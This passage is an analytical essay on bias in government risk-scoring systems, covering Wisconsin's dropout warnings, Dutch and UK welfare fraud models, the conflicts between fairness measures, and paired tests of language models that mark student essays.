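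It is hard to say how much the age of the data mattered. Earlier research had estimated that the system would correctly rank a randomly chosen graduate and non-graduate 86% of the time. Perdomo and colleagues found 80% in practice, using data on about 215,000 students. The scores were also consistently too pessimistic. Changes since training could explain both results, but the original estimate may have been too high. The study's data end in 2021, before the students with reused test scores could have graduated.

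### False alarms in Wisconsin

The state labelled about 11% of students high risk each year. Just under 70% of them graduated on time, compared with 97% of the students it labelled low risk. Most high-risk labels were therefore false alarms, even though the system was clearly better than guessing.

Todd Feathers investigated Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System for The Markup, a technology news organisation. In PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023), he said that it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate, and wrong more often about Black and Hispanic students than about White students. None of the students he spoke to had known the system existed. Black and Hispanic students feared that a label would reinforce teachers' prejudices before the teachers had met them.

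Perdomo and colleagues found that, among students who had an 80% chance of graduating, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students closer to 0.6. A lower score means higher predicted risk, so a school that started with the lowest scores would help White students before equally at-risk non-White students.

Both findings can be true. If the system labels Black students high-risk much more often than White students, it will give the label to more Black students who would have graduated anyway, but it can still underestimate Black students' risk relative to White students'. Which problem is worse depends on whether the label mostly lowers teachers' expectations or brings tutoring.

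### Whether the predictions helped students

Some false flags might be successes, because a flagged student who gets help may graduate as a result. To test this, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These students had almost identical scores, so a difference in their graduation rates would probably come from the label and whatever help it brought. The analysis used 1,888 students in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

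The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. A 5-point benefit would be valuable, but the data are also compatible with no benefit. Feathers told PBS Wisconsin that the researchers had found no impact, a stronger claim than their revised analysis supports. Perdomo and colleagues kept the more cautious conclusion when they published the study in 2025. The estimate applies only to students near the cut-off and is far too small to explain why nearly 70% of high-risk students graduated.

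The state defended the labels as a way to get help to students. "I wish we didn't need a label to open those doors," a spokesperson told PBS Wisconsin, adding that schools must be able to identify the students who need support. This defence is reasonable if the labels do get students help. García Mathewson (2023) explains in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that this uncertainty also matters legally, because US governments generally need a compelling reason to treat people differently by race, and preventing dropouts is a weaker reason if the system doesn't prevent them.

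In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores. It told school districts that it was pausing the system to explore tools that would better meet the needs of staff and students. It did not mention bias, and it advised schools to use local data in the meantime.

### Why deleting race or nationality is not enough

Deleting a sensitive input, such as recorded race, stops a model from treating two otherwise identical people differently because of that input. But other inputs can reproduce much of the same pattern, as claim details may have done for nationality in the Advances model.

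A model can pick up information about race even when students' race is left out of its data. In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the data and another only on data about students' schools and districts, leaving out each student's race, test scores and attendance. They then looked at the 11% of students each model rated most at risk. In the first model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the second's. The second model did nearly as well because Wisconsin's schools are so segregated that you can infer a lot about a student's race from their school. Five high schools out of more than 500 produce 10% of the state's dropouts, and over two-thirds of the students at those five are Black or Hispanic.

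The researchers still recommend the school-level approach because it is simpler and points to things a state can change, such as class sizes and facilities. They argue it would raise graduation rates just as much, but this assumes help works equally well for both groups of students. The approach also gives every student in a district the same score, so it can miss a struggling student at a successful school.

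Removing race as an input may hurt the group that the change is meant to protect. In 2019–20, 75% of Wisconsin's Black students graduated on time, compared with over 94% of White students, so the race input probably lowered Black students' scores. Removing it could raise those scores and move Black students further down the queue for help. In a fraud model, by contrast, the same change would spare people an investigation.

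Removing proxies as well is harder than it sounds. Rotterdam planned to exclude any input with a correlation of 0.3 or more with a protected characteristic (where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), and to look more closely at those between 0.25 and 0.3. But weak proxies add up. Ten inputs that each have a correlation of 0.2 with origin, and none with each other, have a combined correlation of about 0.63:

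R = √(10 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.63

All ten would pass the city's numerical test. Rotterdam also planned to check the final selection, so that if 40% of recipients were women, 40% of those selected would be too. That could catch what the test of single inputs missed, at least for the groups the city checked.

Deleting an input also does not correct the records a model learns from. The Dutch police removed the share of residents with a non-Western migration background from a model that predicts where crime will happen. But van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) point out in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the model still learns from past crime reports. If those reports reflect where police used to look, the model can reproduce the old pattern without the deleted input. The same chapter lists the Dutch student-grant checks among the systems that disadvantaged people with a migration background.

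Deleting data about people's groups also makes a system harder to audit, because auditors need that data to compare how the system treats each group. An agency can remove race from a model's inputs and keep it for testing. If it deletes race from its records altogether, or never collects it, nobody can check directly whether the remaining inputs act as proxies for race. DWP had a similar problem when too few claimants answered its equality questions.

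In Rotterdam, the benefit files contained enough information to test for proxies for most protected characteristics, but not for origin. To test for origin, the city needed population register data on people's country of origin, their parents' countries of birth and their past nationalities. The city's lawyers approved the use of these data on condition that they never went into the model. One data scientist would have access, use the data at two agreed points and then destroy them. Those limits protect privacy, but an auditor who wanted to repeat the test a year later would have to obtain the data again.

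## Measuring differences between groups

The tests of Rotterdam's model could not show how often it was wrong about each group because they lacked data on outcomes. Even with that data, an assessor has to choose which measure to use to compare groups, and the same system can treat two groups equally on one measure and very unequally on another.

### Four measures of equal treatment

| Measure | What has to be the same in each group | Whom it protects |
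|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The share of all people whom the system flags | The group as a whole, from more checks than others get |
| Equal false-flag rates | The share of people with nothing wrong whom the system flags | Honest people |
| Equal detection rates | The share of true cases that the system flags | People who need help, if a flag brings help |
| Equal precision | The share of flags that are correct | Flagged people, whose flags should mean the same whatever their group |

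Selection rates are the easiest measure to compare because they don't require knowing which flags were right, which is useful when outcome records are unreliable. But an office could equalise selection rates by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, which would be unfair to honest people in the second group.

False-flag rates matter most when being flagged is a burden, and detection rates matter most when it brings help. If a dropout warning system finds most of the struggling White students but few of the struggling Black students, many Black students miss out on the help a flag would bring. In a fraud check, a low detection rate for one group mostly benefits the fraudsters in that group.

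Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If flags on one group are correct half as often as flags on another, a reviewer who treats all flags alike will be too suspicious of the first group.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a fraud model scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. The base rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups the model finds 60% of the true cases, and half of its flags are correct.

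| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Honest people flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 12% | 24% |
| False-flag rate | 60 of 900, or 6.7% | 120 of 800, or 15% |

The model has the same detection rate and precision in both groups, yet an honest person in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group A. The gap arises because group B has more true cases, not because anyone made an arithmetic error or built prejudice into the model. At 50% precision, more true cases also mean more false flags, and in group B these fall on fewer honest people.

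The office could raise the threshold for group B until the model flags only 53 (6.7%) of the group's honest people. The model would then also miss more fraud in that group, so the detection rates would no longer match. Or the office could lower the threshold for group A until the model flags 135 honest people there, which would equalize the rates by wrongly flagging 75 more people.

The general formula follows from counting. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *d* its detection rate and *v* the precision of its flags. Correct flags make up a share *bd* of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* false ones. Dividing the false flags by the honest share of the group, 1 − *b*, gives the false-flag rate *f*:

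f = d × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v

For group A this is 0.6 × 0.1/0.9 × 1, or 6.7%, and for group B it is 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 1, or 15%. If *d* and *v* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, *f* must differ too, unless the model makes no false flags or catches no true cases. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores in 2016. They showed that if a score means the same thing in both groups, the groups can have the same average score among true cases and the same average score among everyone else only if their base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

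Better accuracy still greatly reduces both false-flag rates and the gap between them. With 90% precision instead of 50%, the rates would be 0.7% and 1.7%. Group B's rate would still be 2.25 times as high, but the gap would shrink from over 8 percentage points to less than 1.

Both proofs arose from a dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as higher risk, among those in one Florida county who did not reoffend. The software's vendor replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica had compared false-flag rates, while the vendor had compared precision. Both claims could be roughly right because the recorded reoffending rate was higher for Black defendants.

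The formula uses whatever base rates are recorded in the data, even when those rates partly reflect where police look. An assessor should check how the recorded outcomes came about before accepting that a conflict between measures is unavoidable.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair welfare algorithm. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among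 them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so that staff could see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch algorithm register, one employee there checked whether the case was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

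Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, had the city run tests on the city's confidential data, and found the same kind of problem as in Rotterdam. Over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city also admitted the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

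Lighthouse Reports published enough figures for the original model to compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on all four measures. (The detection rates follow from the other numbers.)

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False-flag rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Detection rate | 44% | 59% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

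The model flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants, both overall and among those who should not have been flagged. However, its precision was lower for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on one of them was more likely to be wrong.

Amsterdam chose the measure in the last row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it considered precision more a measure of the model's efficiency than of its effect on vulnerable groups. That reasoning is sensible, but the chosen measure has a weakness: it divides wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. In the data behind the table, about 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each whole group, an honest Dutch applicant would have had a 26% chance of being flagged and an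 honest non-Dutch applicant a 35% chance. Among ordinary applicants, nearly all of whom are honest, dividing by the whole group would give almost the same result as dividing by honest applicants alone.

### Correcting the bias, and what happened next

The city first tried the model on applications it had received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

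Amsterdam then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, though, Lighthouse Reports judged the first model to be more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, which changes how much each past case counts without changing anyone's record. Suppose the data contain 100 applicants with a Western nationality, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them worth investigating. In a common version of the method, each of those 60 non-Western cases counts as 50/60, or 0.83, and each of the other 40 counts as 50/40, or 1.25. The weights are reversed for the Western cases, with 1.25 for the 40 worth investigating and 0.83 for the other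 60. After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so inputs that merely correlate with nationality are much less useful to the model.

After the city's correction, Western and non-Western applicants in the test set were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. But the gap in precision grew. The gap in false-flag rates between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew.

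When base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, the groups can't be equal on every measure at once. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure must always increase it on another. Reweighting can't be relied on to narrow several gaps together, because it adds no new information about who has made a mistake.

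In the summer of 2023 the city let the reweighted model screen every new application for about three months. The results were poor:

- Women were 22% more likely than men to get a wrong flag, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to get one than non-Dutch applicants. Both gaps had reversed since the first test.
- The number of investigations went up, when the whole point had been to reduce it.
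- The chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed from what caseworkers had achieved.

The extra investigations probably arose because the model learned from data in which over half the cases were worth investigating, which tends to make a model score ordinary applicants too high. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but the applicants of 2023 may have differed from the earlier ones, so that a correction fitted to the old cases went too far on the new ones. Chance may also have played a part, as Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22%. The city could not check whether caseworkers would have done any better with the same applicants, because the model had replaced them completely. It could have made that comparison by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers.

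In November 2023 Amsterdam announced that it would shelve the pilot. (The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still carries the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff do, next to the status "out of use".)

### What people concluded from Smart Check

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents the project as a failure despite consultants, bias audits and hundreds of thousands of euros in spending. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had seen it from the start as an experiment to find out whether the model would work. On that view, the safeguards worked, because the city tested the model and then stopped the pilot.

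Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, thought the plan had "fundamental [and] unfixable problems" before the pilot began. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, agreed. It got the city to drop age and several other inputs, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Koning felt that the council, fearing another scandal, would never have agreed to any version.

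That may be true, but the council's argument doesn't depend on fear or on any of the measures above. A city can spread needless investigations evenly across groups and still carry out far too many. Other critics disagree about how far to restrict these systems. The Pulitzer Center article reports that Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that checks public algorithms, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, while Amnesty International thinks the public sector should not use AI for such decisions at all.

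The pilot can't settle that disagreement. It is good evidence that a correction can work on one set of cases and fail on the next, so an agency has to repeat its bias tests once a system is live. It is weaker evidence that no model could have worked, because a badly set threshold spoiled the comparison. Abandoning the model left Amsterdam relying on caseworkers, whose own bias the city had discovered only by testing for it.

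### What the Universal Credit figures show

DWP publishes two of the four measures for its Advances model. It compares how often the model flags each group (selection) and how often staff then refuse the flagged requests (precision, if a refusal is taken as proof of fraud). The analysis covers all requests the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025, except that it includes only one, picked at random, for anyone who made several. DWP does not give the total, but the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch puts it at around a million people a year in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

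Each figure below is a ratio to a comparison group, which DWP chose because it was the largest.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Flag upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
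| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP counts a result as good when the two ratios are "consistent", meaning both are above 1 or both are below 1. It therefore accepts the results for people under 35, because the model flags them more often and staff uphold those flags more often. It also accepts the results for couples, because both ratios are below 1.

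That seems too generous. A flag on a couple's request is only about a quarter as likely to lead to a refusal as a flag on a single person's. DWP says it wants flags to follow the prevalence of fraud in each group. If they did, and the model caught a similar share of fraud in each group, the second ratio would be close to 1 for every group. By that standard, the result for couples is among the worst in the table and the result for non-UK nationals is the best, yet DWP approved the result for couples and marked the one for non-UK nationals for further action. Someone concerned about false flags would still worry about non-UK nationals, for the reasons given earlier, but that is a different measure, which DWP doesn't publish.

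No one can tell from the published figures whether couples get more false flags than single claimants, because DWP gives ratios without the rates behind them. If 15% of flags on single claimants are correct, couples get about 0.94 times as many false flags per thousand requests as single claimants do. If 50% are correct, they get 1.46 times as many. DWP sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, partly to monitor missed fraud. It could probably use that sample to estimate detection and false-flag rates for the larger groups.

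DWP reasonably warns against reading too much into any of these numbers. Fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may resemble honest requests from a particular group even if no one in that group has committed fraud. This is a reason not to blame the group, but its honest members still get extra checks because criminals have imitated them.

### Statistical significance and practical importance

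A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, but it may still be too small to matter. If a model flags 2.0% of a million people in one group and 2.1% of a million in another, chance would almost never produce that difference, yet it amounts to only one extra flag per thousand people. If each group has 100 people and the model flags 4 in one and 8 in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance, even though a true doubling would be serious.

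DWP therefore applies two tests. It uses 95% confidence intervals to judge whether a ratio's difference from 1 is statistically significant, and it calls a ratio "notable" only if it falls below 0.80 or above 1.25, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The ratio of 1.13 for people aged 25 to 34 is significant but not notable. The ratio of 49.24 for people aged 66 and over is both, but DWP advises caution because they make up only 0.1% of the data. Most people that age can't claim Universal Credit, and those who can are in unusual circumstances, such as having a younger partner.

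Of the 16 ratios in the table, 15 are statistically significant. If the groups were the same, about one in 20 comparisons would be significant by chance, so chance does not plausibly explain the overall pattern.

The four-fifths rule is a crude test. It ignores how common flags are. A ratio of 1.2 passes, but it could mean 12 flags per thousand people against 10, or 240 against 200. The result also depends on whether the rule is applied to the people flagged or the people not flagged. If a model flags 4% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio of people flagged is 2, which fails, but the ratio of people not flagged is 96 to 98, which passes. Publishing the rates as well as the ratios would solve both problems. The rule also ignores what happens to people after they are flagged. A gap that is tolerable when a flag means a day's delay may not be tolerable when it means a home visit.

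The figure of 0.97 for non-UK nationals is not statistically significant, so any difference in how often staff uphold flags on the two groups is too small for these data to detect. This does not prove that the rates are equal, and DWP leaves out the confidence interval, which would show how large the difference could be.

### The argument over the Advances model

DWP defends keeping the model mainly by arguing that doing nothing would invite fraud and checking everyone would slow down every honest claimant. It adds that the model is about three times as effective as random selection, that delays are short and that staff make every decision. It also credits the model with helping to cut fraud in advances by more than half.

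Later evidence has weakened the last claim. The fraud was certainly real. The National Audit Office (NAO), the UK's public spending watchdog, found in 2020 that DWP had suffered around 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims for advances in 18 months. But in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, the department's most senior official disclosed that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff refused (Schofield, 2025). Schofield credited a much larger indirect effect to DWP's controls as a whole. DWP's estimates of the remaining fraud are also very uncertain, at £20–85 million for 2021/22 and £0–60 million for 2024/25. It has no programme of random checks designed to measure advances fraud, so it infers these ranges from its wider statistics.

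Critics say such modest savings weaken the case for accepting the disparities. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project said they raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). When Trendall's publication asked whether the model had saved more than it cost, DWP did not say. Big Brother Watch wants a halt to any tool with unexplained bias and accuses DWP of going to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. DWP withheld 17 entries in the official transparency record, saying they could help fraudsters.

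Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then used this as an excuse. DWP analyses answers to its equality questions only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants responded, and too few flagged claimants did. Big Brother Watch instead uses nationality and reported illness as proxies for ethnicity and disability. DWP says nobody should do this, and its objection has some merit because many people from ethnic minorities are British. But DWP has offered no alternative, and without some measure of race it can't show that the model is fair on race either.

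The two sides partly disagree about whether DWP should select requests with the model or at random. If DWP selected the same number at random, non-UK nationals would be checked no more often than anyone else, but DWP would find about a third as much fraud per check. How much that loss matters depends on how much fraud the model really prevents, and £5 million in three years is small compared with the £800 million a year that DWP pays in advances.

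These figures all describe the model before the retraining that DWP promised in 2025. DWP then wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about the model's effectiveness in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated July and published in September. In between, the IMA closed its inquiry without further action.

The further model that DWP was testing in November 2026 could affect many more people. It selects existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which claimants have to send documents to prove their payments are right. According to NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, DWP had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025 and saved an estimated £581 million, but the reviews found errors in a smaller share of claims than it had expected. That shortfall is a decent argument for better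 targeting, but it also means that many people with correct claims have gone through a review. One man told Big Brother Watch that the demands for evidence had put him under serious "psychological strain". IBTimes UK reported researchers' warnings that the new model could disadvantage some claimants. It would be easiest to decide which measure of fairness the model has to meet, and to collect the data for checking, while DWP is still testing it.

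### Looking for bias without group data

Many organisations have no data on ethnicity, and privacy law often discourages them from collecting it. A method that Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested can do part of the job without it. They applied it to the algorithm that the Dutch student finance agency used to help choose which grant recipients to check. That algorithm scored students on their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. The method works roughly like this:

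1. Choose the outcome to compare, here whether the algorithm rated a student as high risk.
2. Set aside 20% of the students, and treat the rest as one large cluster.
3. Find the cluster in which the outcome varies most, and split it into two clusters of students with similar characteristics.
4. Repeat until any further split would make a cluster too small.
5. Assign the students from the 20% to the clusters they most resemble, and test whether the outcome differs between clusters.

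The last step matters because a search for the most unusual cluster will nearly always find something, even in random data. A real difference should reappear among students who were not included in the search. The researchers also require stronger evidence when they test several clusters, since each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

For 214,599 students from 2014, the method produced three clusters.

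| Students | Typical members | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | University students, mostly living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 123,203 | Students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 35,042 | Mostly vocational students living nearer their parents | 50% | 41% |

The method did not use the figures in the last column. Holstege and colleagues estimated them afterwards from the national statistics office's totals, to check the clusters against a group that an earlier audit had found to be at a disadvantage. The clusters matched that group.

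This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The algorithm used only three inputs, and the method sorted students by those same three, so it was bound to find clusters with very different risk ratings. A model with hundreds of inputs would be a much harder test. Selection rates were also the only measure the researchers could compare across the whole population, because the agency had manually reviewed just 3,179 students and nobody knew whether the other students' ratings were right.

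They present the clusters as a starting point for human experts, and the method can offer little more than that. Without the national statistics, an auditor would have learned that the algorithm singled out vocational students who lived near their parents, but would still have had to know or guess which families those students tend to come from.

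## Testing language models used on students' work

The Dutch student-grant algorithm had three inputs and one output, so an auditor could describe exactly what it did. A language model that marks essays is harder to describe. Its developers trained it to predict text and then to give answers that people liked, and neither is the same as judging an essay. It marks essays because a teacher instructs it to, and different instructions would slightly change how it marks. Asking which variable it predicts won't give an assessor a useful answer, although it would for an algorithm that predicts health costs or graduation.

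The training data don't help much either, because companies rarely disclose what text they used, and a full list still wouldn't show how the model weighs an essay's vocabulary against its argument. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* calls current models "black boxes" and notes that the regulator's rules don't allow AI to be the only marker of a qualification.

An auditor can test a model for bias by giving it the same essay twice and changing only one detail about the student. The right mark is the same both times, so the auditor doesn't need to know it. This *paired test* avoids the problems with two other methods. Comparing the average marks of two groups can't settle whether the model is biased, because the groups may have written essays of different quality. Comparing the model's marks with human marks is an imperfect check, because human markers have prejudices too.

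### How to run a paired test

1. Collect real work from across the whole range of marks, on the kind of assignment the school sets.
2. Make two versions of each piece that differ only in the student's name or in one sentence about their background. Use several names for each group, because a single name can also suggest age or social class.
3. Submit each version several times, in a new session each time, with the prompt and settings that teachers use.
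4. Average the marks for each version and subtract one average from the other. Count how many students would get a different grade.
5. Compare the comments. Readers who don't know which version they have can count how many comments praise the work, correct its grammar or challenge its argument.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

The table shows marks out of 100 for five essays from an invented test. One version of each essay states that the student's first language is English, and the other states that it is Korean. Each mark is the average of five runs.

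| Essay | "English" | "Korean" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 70 | −2 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| 3 | 61 | 58 | −3 |
| 4 | 55 | 56 | +1 |
| 5 | 49 | 48 | −1 |
| Average | 60.2 | 59.2 | −1.0 |

Five pairs are too few to rule out luck, because the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about −3 to +1. With many pairs, the margin of error is roughly 2*s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences (1.6 here) and *n* is the number of pairs. If 200 pairs had the same average and spread, the margin would be only 0.2 marks, and luck could no longer plausibly explain the gap. If the auditor instead compared 200 essays by English speakers with 200 *different* essays by Korean speakers, the margin would be about 1.7 marks because essays vary so much, and the auditor would probably miss the gap.

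Essay 3 drops from 61 to 58. At UK universities, that moves the student from an upper second (2:1), awarded for 60 to 69, to a lower second (2:2), awarded for 50 to 59.

Testing for bias by changing the writing itself is more complicated than changing the student's name. A name has no bearing on an essay's quality, so a consistent gap in marks between names is bias. But an essay rewritten in a dialect, or with a language learner's mistakes, should get a lower mark if the criteria reward standard English, so the auditor has to decide in advance what the criteria allow the marker to penalise.

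### The Cambridge-led study of 761 essays

A paired test can show that a model treats students alike but not that it marks well, so researchers usually compare its marks with human ones. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* reports on a Cambridge-led project that did this with 761 psychology essays, which 125 students at three UK universities had submitted for real assessments between 2022 and 2025. The team tried 27 prompt designs on each of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and combined the three models' marks.

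| University | Essays | Same degree band as human mark | Average gap in marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and gives more weight to larger disagreements. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two human markers often agree only moderately about essays, and the Cambridge figure is close to what OpRaise would expect from them. The other two figures are lower. All the figures may be slightly too high, because the team chose the best prompts using 153 of the essays and then included those essays in the results.

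According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect that the range of marks explains why the models did better on the Cambridge essays. The range was narrowest at Cambridge, where students wrote every essay in an exam hall, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where all the essays were coursework. A marker who gives every essay a middling mark will be right more often when most essays deserve one, so the models may not have understood the Cambridge essays any better than the others.

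The models were at least consistent. When the team had them re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini and Claude gave identical marks 98–99% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 84%. The models also agreed with one another more than with the human markers. A university that used one model to check another would therefore be falsely reassured when both made the same mistake.

One mistake the models shared was a tendency to give higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider range of words or had more complex sentences. These effects were small, but human marks had almost no relationship with the same features. The tendency could plausibly disadvantage students who write in a second language, but OpRaise did not compare marks by first language, race or gender, so its results can't show whether it did.

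### What happens when marks bunch in the middle

Every model also gave marks closer to the middle than the human marks were. On average, the models gave several marks fewer to an essay with a human mark of 75 and several more to one with a human mark of 50. The spread of the models' marks was 0.47 to 0.82 times that of the human marks, depending on the model and the university.

A simple formula shows what this does to students. If a model moves every mark towards 60 and keeps a share *k* of the distance, an essay that deserves *m* gets:

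m′ = 60 + k(m − 60)

With *k* at 0.5, an essay that deserves 78 gets 69 and misses a First, while one that deserves 38, normally a fail, gets 49 and passes. Even with *k* at 0.82, the failing essay gets 42 and still passes. The strongest students lose the marks that set them apart when they apply for jobs or further study, and the weakest may not be offered help because they appear to be coping.

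Some of this pattern would appear with any second marker, because an essay that gets 75 is more likely than most to have had a generous first marker, so a second person would also give it a lower mark on average. That can't explain why the models' marks were so much less spread out overall, particularly at the 0.47 end of the range.

The team gave the models the expected distribution of marks and a warning about the bias, but the bias persisted. A university could spread the marks out afterwards, but that would also magnify the errors, and it wouldn't correct the order of the essays. At Manchester Metropolitan, the rank correlation between the models' marks and the human ones was only 0.36.

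Compression gives two equally good essays the same mark whoever wrote them, so it isn't in itself bias against a group. It can still affect groups unequally, because a group with many outstanding students will lose more Firsts. It can also make a model look fairer than it is. If two groups' average marks differ by six, setting *k* to 0.5 shrinks the gap to three, even though the model is no better at recognising good work from either group.

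Christodoulou and Wheadon report more favourable evidence in *The black box of AI assessment*. They work for No More Marking, a company whose AI judges choose the better of two pieces of children's writing, which avoids the problem of middling marks. The AI judges agreed with human judges 82–83% of the time, and humans agreed with each other about 85% of the time. Many of the large disagreements came from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. This is a company's account of its own product, and an overall agreement rate could hide worse agreement for a small group of pupils. But it is a good reason not to generalise from the Manchester Metropolitan results to all AI marking.

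Agreement between AI and human marks also depends on the type of question. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025) found high agreement for written answers and chemical reactions, but less for calculations and graphs.

### Marks and first language

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest recent comparison by first language. Gayed used a version of Google's Gemma 3 model trained on 480 marked essays to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. There were 1,100 essays from each of 11 first languages, and human raters had already sorted them into low, medium and high bands.

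Within each band assigned by human raters, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. The model moved 52% of the European group's low-band essays into a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

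This gap could reflect bias or real differences in quality within each band. The bands are broad, and if German speakers' "medium" essays were mostly near the top of the band and Japanese speakers' mostly near the bottom, a fair marker would produce a gap too. Gayed raises this possibility and can't rule it out. The published figures give it some support. The 11 languages rank in almost the same order by how generously the model scored their speakers as by how many of their essays human raters put in the high band, as one would expect if stronger groups were also stronger within each band. This doesn't exclude bias, because a model that marked down the phrasing of weaker groups would produce the same order. The original human scores, which aren't public, would help to separate the two explanations.

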